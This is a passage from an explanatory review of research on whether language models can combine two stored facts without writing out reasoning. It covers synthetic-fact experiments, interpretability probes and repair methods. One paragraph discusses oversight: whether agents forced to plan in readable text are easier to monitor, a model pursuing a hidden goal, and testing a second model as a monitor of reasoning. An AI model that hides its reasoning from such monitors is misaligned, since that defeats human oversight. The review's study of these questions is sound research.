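For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct answers was nearly identical to the loss on the shuffled ones throughout training. (The researchers could not run this check on the OpenAI models.) So Llama and Qwen were not slowly approaching the right answers, a possibility that a score of zero out of 243 could not rule out. The average loss could hide progress on a few couples, but there was no general improvement that looked likely to lead to correct answers with more of the same training.

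### Both facts in one document

In the next experiment, Balesni and colleagues changed only where the facts appeared. Each document now contained both facts about a couple, in order: "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama then answered some of the two-hop questions directly.

The researchers themselves offer a simpler explanation for this result than composition. When the model learns to predict "Showing" in the combined document, "Russ" is already in the context, so training can strengthen a direct link from $e_1$ to $e_3$, the same kind of shortcut as a link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. With separate documents, "Russ" is never in the context when the model learns to predict "Showing", so no such link can form. The person has to come before the city because a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer from B back to A.

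Two related facts rarely appear next to each other in ordinary text, so the researchers put other material between them. Sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference. Facts about other couples hurt performance more. In these tests, a document listed the spouses of several people and then the birthplaces of all those spouses. With three extra couples, direct accuracy fell to about 5%, averaged over three runs. With ten, it was at chance, although the loss was still lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones.

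The shuffled-answer test was useful in the first experiment, but here it cannot establish whether a model has composed the facts. A reader commenting on Balesni and colleagues' forum post about their revised paper pointed out that a model might just associate each name with all the cities in its document. Shuffled answers mostly come from other documents, so this model would have a lower loss on the correct answers without having composed anything. It would also score 25% if it perfectly remembered the four cities in a document and picked one at random, or 9% if there were eleven.

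The reader proposed using this kind of guessing as the baseline. Balesni and colleagues replied that they wished they had, and were sympathetic to the view that same-document success "probably doesn't count as true reasoning". The reader then repeated the experiment with three extra couples, got about 25% in one run, and became much more confident that the model was combining the facts. I don't think this result supports that conclusion, because a model picking at random among the four cities would be expected to score 25%.

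The reader also suggested a better test, which is to count how often the wrong answers are other cities from the same document. If the right city comes up clearly more often than any of the others, association with the document as a whole cannot explain it. This works only if the same group of couples always appears together. If the other couples in Russ's documents vary, Showing is the city that appears with him most often, so plain association would favour it too.

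### Both facts in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues also gave Llama the facts in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The prompt listed 22 facts in random order, covering the marriages and birthplaces of eleven couples, and then asked about one of the couples. Llama's direct accuracy was again above zero, but a model could also get 9% here by naming any city on the list, so a score only slightly above zero would mean little.

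Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, tested base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had not been instruction-tuned. When a prompt states that one man is the father of a second, who is the father of a third, the models can name the first man's grandson. When the prompt also describes another family, they guess between the two grandsons.

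To find out how this happens, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with only three layers on prompts that each contained five two-hop chains. The symbols changed roles in every prompt, so there was nothing to memorise. For the first 400 or so training steps, the model learned to pick one of the five final entities at random. It could do this without following any chain, because a bridge entity appears twice in its chain, as the object of one fact and the subject of the next, while a final entity appears once. Somewhere around step 800, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. By then the model was following the chain:

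1. In the first layer, the object of each fact copies in the identity of its subject. "Hay" now carries a trace of "Russ", and "Showing" carries a trace of "Hay".
2. In the second layer, the question about Russ finds the entity that carries his trace, and copies "Hay".
3. In the third layer, it uses "Hay" to find "Showing" in the same way.

(The names stand in for the symbols Guo and colleagues used.) Attention does all of this. Removing the MLPs barely changed the result, whereas a model that recalls facts from its weights relies heavily on its MLPs. Success with facts in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can chain two facts it has to recall.

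Direct answers can be fragile even when both facts are in the prompt. Guo and colleagues found signs that the large models use the guessing procedure after pretraining, and that a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to teach them to follow the chain. *Physics of Language Models* also reports that the ability to combine facts in a prompt begins to appear only in its largest pretraining runs, and that adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removes most of the advantage over guessing.

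### One invented fact and one real fact

Neither of those successes shows that a model can combine two stored facts it learned separately. To test this, Balesni and colleagues added an experiment in which only the first fact was synthetic. They taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. Scala is a real language, created by Martin Odersky. They then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language.

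| | Entity or fact | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | Nadia → Scala | Fine-tuning |
| Second hop | Scala → Martin Odersky | Pretraining |
| Two-hop question | Nadia → Martin Odersky | Nowhere |

Nadia was invented for the experiment, so pretraining cannot have linked her to Odersky. The fine-tuning data contained only first-hop facts, so it did not mention him. This rules out the learned association between the two names that might explain the same-document result.

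The researchers built 17 datasets of this kind, each with around 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question about the real entities. The model answered more than 99% of the first-hop questions and about 65% of the second-hop questions correctly. Without a chain of thought, it got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, since a dataset about 20 people and their favourite languages has few possible answers. But the loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on shuffled ones. In this experiment, that is good evidence that the model did more than guess, because guessing would not favour the creator who belongs with Nadia over the others.

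This is a clear success, but a weak one. If the model had combined the facts every time, it would have scored about 65%, the rate at which it knew the second fact. It actually scored less than a third of that. Results also varied considerably with the type of bridge and the type of answer.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the benchmark with 18 sets of facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 17% on Llama 3 8B and 11% on Qwen 2.5 7B, with ceilings of 67% and 66%, the scores each model could have reached if it always used the facts it had learned. Shi describes the 17% as the two-hop curse, while Balesni and colleagues treat almost the same score as "definitive evidence" of latent reasoning. These descriptions are compatible because Shi compares the score with the ceiling, and Balesni and colleagues compare it with chance. It seems clearer to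 reserve "curse" for the fully synthetic case, in which the models show no sign of composing facts. Shi also raised the scores to 49% and 41% with a different training loss, so part of the shortfall comes from how ordinary fine-tuning stores the first fact.

Llama partly succeeded without fine-tuning on any two-hop questions, whereas the models in the Russ and Hay case failed even after 13,500 examples of direct two-hop answers. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that differences in learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing did not explain the gap. They have no firm explanation, although *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) suggests that models learn to restate entities during pretraining, and that this ability partly supports composition.

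Balesni and colleagues summarise their result as showing that the model succeeds whenever one of the two facts is natural. Their experiment supports only half of that claim, because the natural fact always came second. To test the reverse order, one would teach the model an invented fact about Scala, such as its mascot's name, and then ask for the mascot of the language that Odersky created. A forum reader who had worked on *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* raised this point, and Balesni and colleagues replied that they had not tried it, though another researcher, Jiahai Feng, had run a similar experiment.

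That reader had reason to ask, because *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* presents evidence that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not to answer them with a chain of thought. We would not expect a model to learn every obscure fact twice. The reader had also found that, with synthetic data, both facts needed to have appeared in the right position in some other two-hop question. The link from Scala to Odersky may well have done so in pretraining. Nadia's favourite language had not, but the model could still use it as a first hop, so the Nadia result remains puzzling on this account too.

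### From "The Two-Hop Curse" to "Lessons"

The November 2024 version of Balesni and colleagues' paper did not include the experiment with Nadia. It reported only the failure with separate documents and the successes with shared documents and prompts. The researchers concluded that models could combine facts directly "only when" the facts had already appeared together, and that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". They raised the possibility of a fundamental limitation, comparable to the reversal curse (the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B").

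Balesni and colleagues found support for the two-hop curse in questions about real facts. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, questions from a dataset built by Biran and colleagues, and counted only cases in which the model knew both facts. Without a chain of thought, the models scored zero on more than half of the question categories, but they had at least some success on most categories when they wrote out the steps. The researchers speculated that the successes without a chain of thought came from categories whose facts had appeared together in pretraining.

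The revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, withdraws the general conclusion. Llama could sometimes connect Nadia and Odersky without ever having seen them together, which is enough to refute the "only when" in the earlier claim. Balesni and colleagues now call language models "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They no longer suggest a fundamental limitation, and they have dropped the word "curse" from the title. The real-fact results, extended to 19 models, now appear in the introduction as an example of a gap that is hard to interpret and may be narrowing in larger models, rather than as evidence of a general inability. Later results also suggest that the gap is narrowing. On the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

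The revised version also dropped a claim about safety. The first version argued that if models cannot reason without writing, AI agents would be easier to oversee, because they would have to plan in text that people can read, and it would be harder for a model to pursue a hidden goal. The revised version warns against taking this kind of reassurance from tests on invented facts. It recommends giving agents realistic tasks and testing whether a second model that reads their reasoning can catch misbehaviour.

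The original failure remained after the revision, although the researchers changed how much they were willing to infer from it. All four models still answer at chance when both facts are synthetic and come from separate documents. Two attempts to fix this also failed. One trained the first facts into lower layers than the second facts, and the other added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally.

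One forum reader thought Balesni and colleagues had retreated too far. The reader argued that simple differences between how models and people learn are worth finding, and that a messy result in this case does not mean there are no clean ones elsewhere. Balesni and colleagues accepted that they might have "over-updated a bit". They had expected something like the reversal curse, and the Nadia result surprised them.

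### Failures that an experiment can create

Researchers already worried about spurious successes, in which a model has memorised the answer or taken a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues also warn of spurious failures, in which a model that can generally combine facts fails on a particular set because researchers taught it those facts in an unnatural way. Using invented facts guards against spurious successes but may make spurious failures more likely.

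The researchers argue that the 30 phrasings taught the models the underlying facts, as the step-by-step answers confirm. They also point out that the reversal curse affects knowledge from both pretraining and fine-tuning. But sharing that weakness doesn't mean the two kinds of knowledge are equally easy to combine, and the Nadia experiment suggests that they are not.

For the couples in the test, the model also learns only two facts about a bridge entity such as Hay, however many phrasings of them it reads. Pretraining text, by contrast, mentions Scala in connection with its creator, its release date, other languages and much else. A forum reader suggested that two facts may be too few for a model to form a single internal concept of an entity that could connect them, which Balesni and colleagues found plausible. The names might make the problem worse. The researchers used existing words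 to keep each name to one token, so the model has to learn that Hay is a person and Showing is a city although it already associates both words with other meanings. They did not test whether this matters.

About six months later, the reader tested the idea with a matching game. Each set contained linked items such as a country, a colour, a number and an animal, and the model trained on some of the links and had to supply the others. A set of six items has 30 links, counting each direction separately. Pythia 70M, which is less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3 8B, could learn the game from 12 of them. Gemma 3 1B did not learn it when the reader trained only a small set of added weights. These are informal results from a forum comment, and a model might fill in the missing links without going through a bridge, but they suggest that a small model can connect invented facts when each entity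 appears in several of them.

Balesni and colleagues and another forum reader both tried changing the order of training, teaching the single facts first and the direct two-hop examples afterwards, but it didn't work. Balesni and colleagues suggested that the training data may need to reach some threshold of variety before a model learns to combine facts at all, and that the order might help only after that.

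## The "hopping too late" explanation

Biran and colleagues proposed that many two-hop failures happen because the model completes the first hop too late. For example, it might identify John Lennon only after it has passed the layers that hold the fact about his marriage.

The researchers studied six models: Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Pythia (6.9B and 12B). They started with 82,020 questions, removed those they suspected a model could answer through a shortcut, and then drew two samples for each model. One contained questions the model answered correctly, and the other contained questions it got wrong despite knowing both separate facts. They capped the number of questions for each type of bridge entity, which left 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model.

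### From "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono"

Two positions in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" matter most. The phrase that describes the bridge ends at "Imagine", and the model has to produce its answer at "is". Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to both positions at every layer and noted the first layer from which the model could describe Lennon or Ono. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the successes went like this:

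1. In the early layers, the bridge forms at "Imagine". It first became decodable at layer 7.7 on average.
2. In the middle layers, information moves from "Imagine" to "is". The first sign of this came at layer 15.5 on average.
3. The answer then forms at "is", where it first became decodable at layer 16.9 on average. MLP and attention updates that point to it as the most likely next word come much later, around layers 32 and 33.

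For the second step, Biran and colleagues accepted any of three signs: blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers changed the answer, a single update at "is" pointed to the bridge, or they found the bridge there using Patchscopes. At least one sign was present in 82% of the successes.

Patchscopes misses many cases. It found the bridge at "Imagine" in 49% of these successes and the answer at "is" in 71%, so the averages for the two steps come from different sets of questions. Still, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at "is" in all six models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order from tracking a model's hidden states. The bridge was highly probable at the first relation's position by layer 5, and the answer's probability began to rise at the second relation's position in later layers.

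In three of the six models, including Llama 2 13B, the answer became decodable at the last position, "is", slightly earlier on average than the bridge did. So the information may reach that position in some other form, rather than as a recognisable "John Lennon" whose spouse the model then looks up there.

The first hop happens in early layers, so those layers can evidently recall facts. The second hop has to happen in later layers, and Biran and colleagues' main inference is that these may lack the fact it needs. When "John Lennon" appears in ordinary text, the model can recall facts about him in early layers, so it may not have stored them in later ones as well.

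### Does the bridge come later in failures?

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge should tend to appear later in them than in the successes. The Patchscopes results at "Imagine" give this only partial support:

| Model | Layers | Bridge found, successes | Bridge found, failures | First layer, successes | First layer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
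| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes, though in one of those the difference was only 0.2 layers. Even in Llama 3 8B, where the delay was largest, a bridge that appears at layer 12 has 20 layers above it. Lateness could still explain that model's failures if the second fact sits mostly in layers 9 to 12, but the table can't show whether it does.

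In Llama 2 13B, the first hop looks almost identical in successes and failures, but at the end Patchscopes found the right answer in 71% of successes and only 33% of failures. In many of this model's failures, the bridge forms no later than usual, so the problem seems to begin afterward.

Biran and colleagues also report that information tends to leave "Imagine" earlier in failures. In Llama 3 8B, movement was first detected at layer 7.5 in failures and 10.2 in successes. That would be a different timing problem, in which information moves from "Imagine" to "is" before Lennon is represented at "Imagine". But the blocking test was looser for failures, where any change in the text counted, than for successes, where blocking had to make the model lose the right answer. This difference alone would tend to make movement appear earlier in failures.

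### Back-patching

To test the inference more directly, Biran and colleagues gave the early layers a second chance to process what the late layers had worked out. They called the method back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position after a source layer $\ell_s$.
2. Run the same question again. At a lower target layer $\ell_t$, replace the state at that position with the saved one, so that $h_i^{(\ell_t)}\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell_s)}$.
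3. Let the model continue from there and write its answer.
4. Try other pairs of layers with $\ell_t<\ell_s$, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

Suppose the state at "is" contains information about Lennon by layer 25, but the model stores whom he married in layer 10. Copying the state into layer 8 lets layer 10 use it. The method doesn't require extra training or telling the model who the bridge is.

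Patching at "Imagine" repaired between 32% of failures (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B). Patching at "is" repaired between 36% and 62%, and Llama 2 13B again had the lowest rate. These are large effects for a method that changes none of the weights, but the fourth step makes them hard to interpret, because picking out the successful pair requires already knowing the answer.

A 40-layer model has 780 pairs in which the target lies below the source. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 54% of questions. Real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so luck would produce fewer repairs than that. The number of pairs doesn't explain the differences between models, since Pythia 6.9B, with 32 layers, has fewer pairs than Llama 2 13B but twice its repair rate at "Imagine".

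The successful layer pairs also form a pattern. In Llama 2 13B, repairs at the word "is" came mostly from copying activations from upper layers into low ones, as the explanation predicts. Luck alone would not obviously favour those pairs. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers correct, but this adds little evidence because, with so many pairs to choose from, at least one is likely to leave a correct answer unchanged.

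A useful control is to insert a state from a different question and see how often that helps. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, ran this comparison on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using sums with days of the week. The model got 96% of one-step sums right but only 36% of two-step sums, where guessing would give 14%. Across 78 pairs of layers, the pair that worked best changed from one run to the next, and Serval treats back-patching as an unreliable signal. Weekday sums are very different from facts about musicians, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that the best pair may not carry over to new questions.

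Even a genuine repair has more than one possible cause. At "Imagine", the successful source layers in Llama 2 13B were mostly low ones, where the first hop takes place. Those repairs probably gave the model a second attempt at identifying the bridge, so they don't show whether its upper layers lack the marriage fact. At "is", back-patching gives the model access to facts in the lower layers, but also more layers of computation. Biran and colleagues mention both benefits, but their experiment doesn't separate them. They also say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, and that writing out the steps would work far better.

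Shi tested the deadline without searching for a winning pair on each question. Shi took the state a model forms for the correct bridge when it reads a neutral sentence ("This is about" followed by the name) and inserted it at the end of the phrase describing the bridge. Inserting it at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, which was 60 to 90% of the models' accuracy when the question named the bridge. Inserting the same information in late layers did not help.

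So even a good representation of the bridge is of little use to these models if it arrives too late. But Shi chose when the bridge arrived, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model's own representation of it arrives too late.

### Would the right order be enough?

Balesni and colleagues raise an objection based on simple probability. Suppose a model stores each fact in one layer, chosen at random. For any two facts, the first is about equally likely to lie below or above the second, so the order should be right about half the time:

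$$P(\text{first fact lies below second})\approx\tfrac12.$$

If the wrong order were the only problem, a model that knew both facts should answer about 50% of two-hop questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may store some facts more than once. With two copies of the second fact, the order is wrong only if the first fact lies above both copies, which happens a third of the time, so accuracy would be about 67%. But their models performed at chance level on questions about fully synthetic facts.

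The argument works only if facts are scattered at random across layers, which the "hopping too late" explanation doesn't require. Experiments on single facts suggest that models do much of their recall in the same early layers. If both facts are stored in layers 5 to 10 and the bridge isn't ready until layer 11, the model will fail on almost every question, and 50% is not a lower bound.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to impose the right order. They trained Llama 3 8B in stages on the fictional couples from their main experiment:

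1. They taught the first facts ("Russ is married to Hay") while updating only layers 0 to 12.
2. They taught the second facts ("Hay was born in Showing") while updating only layers 12 to 24.
3. They trained on two-hop questions, both with and without written steps, while updating every layer.

The researchers repeated the three stages to limit forgetting. For comparison, they trained another model in the same stages but updated all its layers each time. Staged training made both models somewhat worse at recalling single facts and at written reasoning, although neither ability disappeared. The model with the imposed order did no better than chance when answering new two-hop questions directly. Its loss on those answers fell slightly but stayed close to the chance level.

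This shows that training the first fact into lower layers than the second is not enough to make the model combine them, at least when both facts are synthetic. Lateness could still be a cause, because the experiment controlled which weights changed, not when the bridge became usable. Training on Russ could have stored the fact in layers 0 to 12 in a form that the frozen upper layers, which still run, turn into "Hay" only near the output.

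Or the bridge might arrive in time, but in a form that doesn't trigger the second fact.

### When the model answers with the bridge

The wrong answers show that timing is at most part of the problem. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) classified the errors Llama 2 7B made on 200 examples from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions about real facts. They looked at cases where the model knew both facts separately.

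| What went wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave the bridge | Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen: "France" | 36% |
| The bridge did not form properly | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love": "United Kingdom" or "Italy" | 15% |
| The answer was close to the bridge but did not fit the second relation | Capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated: "Los Angeles" or "New York" | 14% |
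| The model took a shortcut from the head entity | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer: "Italy" | 12% |

The logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly appearing late in only one of these four examples. For "Work from Home", the United States emerged in the last layer, leaving no later layers in which to find its capital. For ORLAN, France appeared in the middle layers but more weakly than when the question named France. For "I Feel Love", the performer, Donna Summer, never appeared. One example per category is weak evidence about a whole category, but lateness seems unlikely to explain most of the errors.

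According to one explanation of the most common error, answering with the bridge entity, late layers do contain the second fact. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) compared Llama 2 7B's scores for three candidate answers to each of 568 questions, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which every entity was a person. The correct answer (here Leopold) scored highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the result of applying the second relation directly to the head entity (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze) in 5.3%.

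At the word "mother", the model has processed only "Mozart's mother", so its upper layers prepare "Maria" as a possible next word. When the model fails, the last token collects this information at around layer 28, leaving only layers 28 to 31 to use it. Those layers contain some of the link from Maria to her husband and raise Leopold's score, but the same information raises Maria's score more, so the model answers "Maria".

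Yu and colleagues say their results partly agree with hopping too late. The bridge does arrive late, but the remaining layers are not empty, and the bridge outcompetes the right answer. Word order probably makes this worse. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has read both relations before it reaches "Imagine", so its state there need not resemble a finished answer to the first question. But the ORLAN question gives its relations in the same order, and the model still answered "France".

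Back attention, the remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, works like back-patching with a learned choice of what to copy. The model first runs normally. A chosen lower layer then attends to states from the higher layers, adds what it finds to its own input, and the model runs again from there:

$$B=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}}W_Q)(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)h_{\text{high}}W_VW_O.$$

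Here $h_{\text{low}}$ is the input to the lower layer and $h_{\text{high}}$ contains the later states. The products with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how relevant each later state is, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the layer copies from those states.

Adding this attention to layer 6 of Llama 3 8B raised accuracy on two-hop questions in Biran and colleagues' dataset from 11.5% to 47.8%. Three other models improved by 30 to 34 percentage points. For the Mozart question, the added attention learned to bring states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token. This is the repair the model would need if the explanation is right.

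Some of this gain may have come from training as such. Yu and colleagues trained the added attention and compared the result with the original models, which had received no comparable training. A fairer comparison comes from their experiment with addition, where they trained every model from scratch on the same sums. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8%, the same transformer with back attention 93.8%, and a two-layer transformer 92.5%. A second pass can thus do the work of a second layer, at least on sums. (Looped transformers make repeated passes a permanent part of the model.)

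Li and colleagues repaired failures without a second pass. They found that the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 had the largest effect on whether the model reached the right answer. Their method, CREME, changes the attention output matrix in such a layer. It starts from two runs, one on the two-hop question and one on the second-hop question with the bridge named. If $k$ is what enters the matrix in the first run and $v$ is what leaves it in the second, CREME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ such that

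$$\hat W^\top k=v,$$

while disturbing its response to other inputs as little as possible.

The edit increased the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer above its original wrong one from 59.5% to 87.5%. On rewordings of the same questions, the share rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. Since $v$ comes from a run that leads to the right answer, the edit might have simply inserted that answer.

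The edit also helped with questions that shared only the first hop, which is harder to explain this way. One edit used the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, Edgar Allan Poe's fictional detective. The model then also changed its answer about the city where Dupin's creator died, from Paris to the correct answer, Baltimore. Across such questions, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 127%.

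The layers above the edit must have supplied Poe's place of death, unless the copied output already contained it. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so those layers are in the upper part of the model. For this question at least, the upper layers seem to have already had the second fact but lacked a usable representation of Poe, the bridge entity.

### Answers that appear before bridges

The explanation also assumes that the model finds the bridge first and the answer second. The early answers that Liu and colleagues found on longer questions, which they call layer-order inversion, count against this. They applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, looking for the first bridge at the head entity and the answer at the last token. These are their figures for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

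| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer | Individual questions with inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that two-hop questions show no inversion. This is true on average, and the order matches the one Biran and colleagues describe. But the answer came first in more than a third of the 258 two-hop questions for which Liu and colleagues could decode both entities.

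Some of these early answers may be noise. When Patchscopes reads a shallow layer, the model tends to describe frequently mentioned entities such as countries and cities, and some will match the answer by chance. Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question. Their two strictest filters cut the answer's average lead on four-hop questions from 1.4 layers to 0.2 and 0.8. In GPT-J, the four-hop answer appeared at layer 9.5, after the first bridge at 5.4.

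Liu and colleagues propose a recall-and-extract account to explain the inversions. In this account, shallow MLP layers recall many candidates at once, including facts suggested by the current entity and possible answers suggested by the whole context. For a question about a head of state, these layers may recall the names of several leaders before the model has identified the country. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer that best fits.

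Experiments on GPT-J gave some causal support for this. Disturbing the shallow layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the head entity did, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last tokens had much less effect than disturbing the head entity, so early guesses about the answer may matter mainly in weaker models.

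On this account, the model fails when its shallow layers don't recall the answer strongly enough or its deeper attention doesn't select it. Back-patching would work because it puts information from deep layers into shallow ones, which strengthens the recall of the answer. Biran and colleagues' repair rates therefore fit both explanations.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that models rely partly on the bridge to answer two-hop questions. They edited the hidden state at the last token so that the logit lens no longer showed the bridge. In layers 15 to 20 of Llama 2 7B, this lowered the probability of the right answer, while removing randomly chosen words from the hidden state had almost no effect. If the model had gone straight to the answer, it would not have needed the bridge in those layers.

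## Which facts can serve as the second hop

Biran and colleagues inferred that a model's upper layers may lack the fact that the second hop needs. It is hard to find out why in a pretrained model, because nobody knows every sentence in its training data that contained the fact. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on random facts. This let them choose which facts appeared in training only on their own and which also appeared inside two-hop examples (compositional exposure).

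### Training far past memorisation

The invented world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts with randomly chosen objects, which makes 40,000 one-hop facts. Every entity and relation is a single token. A two-hop example consists of the head entity, the two relations in the order they apply, and the answer entity, which the model must predict.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 one-hop facts, but they built the two-hop training examples from only 38,000 of them. They then tested the model on two sets of new two-hop questions. In-distribution questions combine two of the 38,000 facts in a way that the training examples did not. Out-of-distribution (OOD) questions combine two of the other 2,000 facts.

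After about 14,000 training steps, the model had mostly memorised the training examples. It got over 99% of them right, but its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had not risen above 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and accuracy on those questions climbed to nearly 100% over roughly 50 times as many steps, a kind of late generalisation called grokking. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions stayed at zero, even when they extended the training to 2 million steps. Larger models learned the in-distribution questions in fewer steps but failed on the same out-of-distribution ones.

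How fast the model learned to compose depended on the ratio

$$\varphi=\frac{\text{two-hop training examples}}{\text{exposed one-hop facts}}.$$

Every two-hop example uses one fact as its first hop and one as its second, so $\varphi$ is also the average number of times an exposed fact appears in each role. It was 7.2 in the run above. At 18, the model reached 96.7% on new in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training set. This is less impressive given that training already included about 95% of the roughly 722,000 two-hop combinations that the 38,000 facts form. The delay between memorising and composing depended on the ratio, and barely changed when Wang and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding entities with $\varphi$ fixed. The model had no success on OOD questions at any ratio.

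For comparison, Balesni and colleagues used one two-hop fact for every two one-hop facts about the couples in their two-hop training examples, a ratio of 0.5. They suggest this ratio may have been too low to make their models compose facts instead of memorising.

### A second copy in the upper layers

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to find out how the trained model answers in-distribution questions:

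1. The lower layers recall the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. By layer 5, the state there contains it.
2. Meanwhile, the state at the second relation's position keeps the identity of that relation.
3. Layers 5 to 8 combine the two and recall the answer.

The bridge was already readable at layer 5 while the model was still answering from memory, but changing the state that contained it had little effect on the answer. That effect grew as the model began to answer new questions, so the long extra training seems mostly to have built the second lookup.

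Wang and colleagues explain the switch by counting what each method has to store. Let $A$ be the number of exposed facts. A model that memorises has to store those facts and every two-hop answer, which comes to $A+\varphi A$ items, or $8.2A$ when $\varphi=7.2$. A model that composes stores every fact in its lower layers and stores those that serve as second hops again in its upper layers, which comes to at most $2A$ items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the method that stores less. Strengthening the penalty made the switch happen sooner, as this explanation predicts.

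It also explains the zero. The model never needs an unexposed fact as a second hop during training, so nothing pushes it to store a copy in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues checked what happens on OOD questions and found the correct bridge and the correct second relation at layer 5, just as on in-distribution ones. The model gets halfway and then has nothing to look up. (It had no such trouble when comparing two entities, a task in which it can look up both facts in the same layers.)

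### Four kinds of question

An OOD question in this experiment lacks exposure for both of its facts, so a failure doesn't show which one is responsible. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in a similar random world. Their design is easiest to see on a small graph in which six facts meet at one bridge entity, Ben:

| Facts that lead to Ben | Facts that lead on from Ben |
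|---|---|
| Ada's mentor is Ben (exposed) | Ben's friend is Dot (exposed) |
| Cal's mentor is Ben (exposed) | Ben's rival is Eve (exposed) |
| Fay's mentor is Ben (only on its own) | Ben's boss is Gus (only on its own) |

Suppose a model trains on all six facts and on a pair of two-hop questions, "Who is Ada's mentor's friend?" (Dot) and "Who is Cal's mentor's rival?" (Eve). New questions then fall into four types. Ye and colleagues label each type with two letters, one for each hop. I means that the fact has compositional exposure, and O means that it doesn't.

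| Type | Question | First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Ada's mentor's rival | Exposed | Exposed | Success |
| OI | Fay's mentor's friend | Unexposed | Exposed | Success, but later |
| IO | Ada's mentor's boss | Exposed | Unexposed | Failure |
| OO | Fay's mentor's boss | Unexposed | Unexposed | Failure |

The graph only illustrates the types, and a real model needs thousands of examples to produce these results. The model can use "Fay's mentor is Ben" as a first hop even though that fact appeared only on its own in training, but it cannot use "Ben's boss is Gus" as a second hop, even though it has often used Ben as a bridge and answers correctly when asked for his boss. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the four-way test and got the same pattern.

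These models learned to predict only the last token of each example, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict every token. That difference doesn't seem to explain the standard transformer's failure. Zhang and Chen trained one to predict every token and found that it still answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge hadn't appeared in the two-hop training examples.

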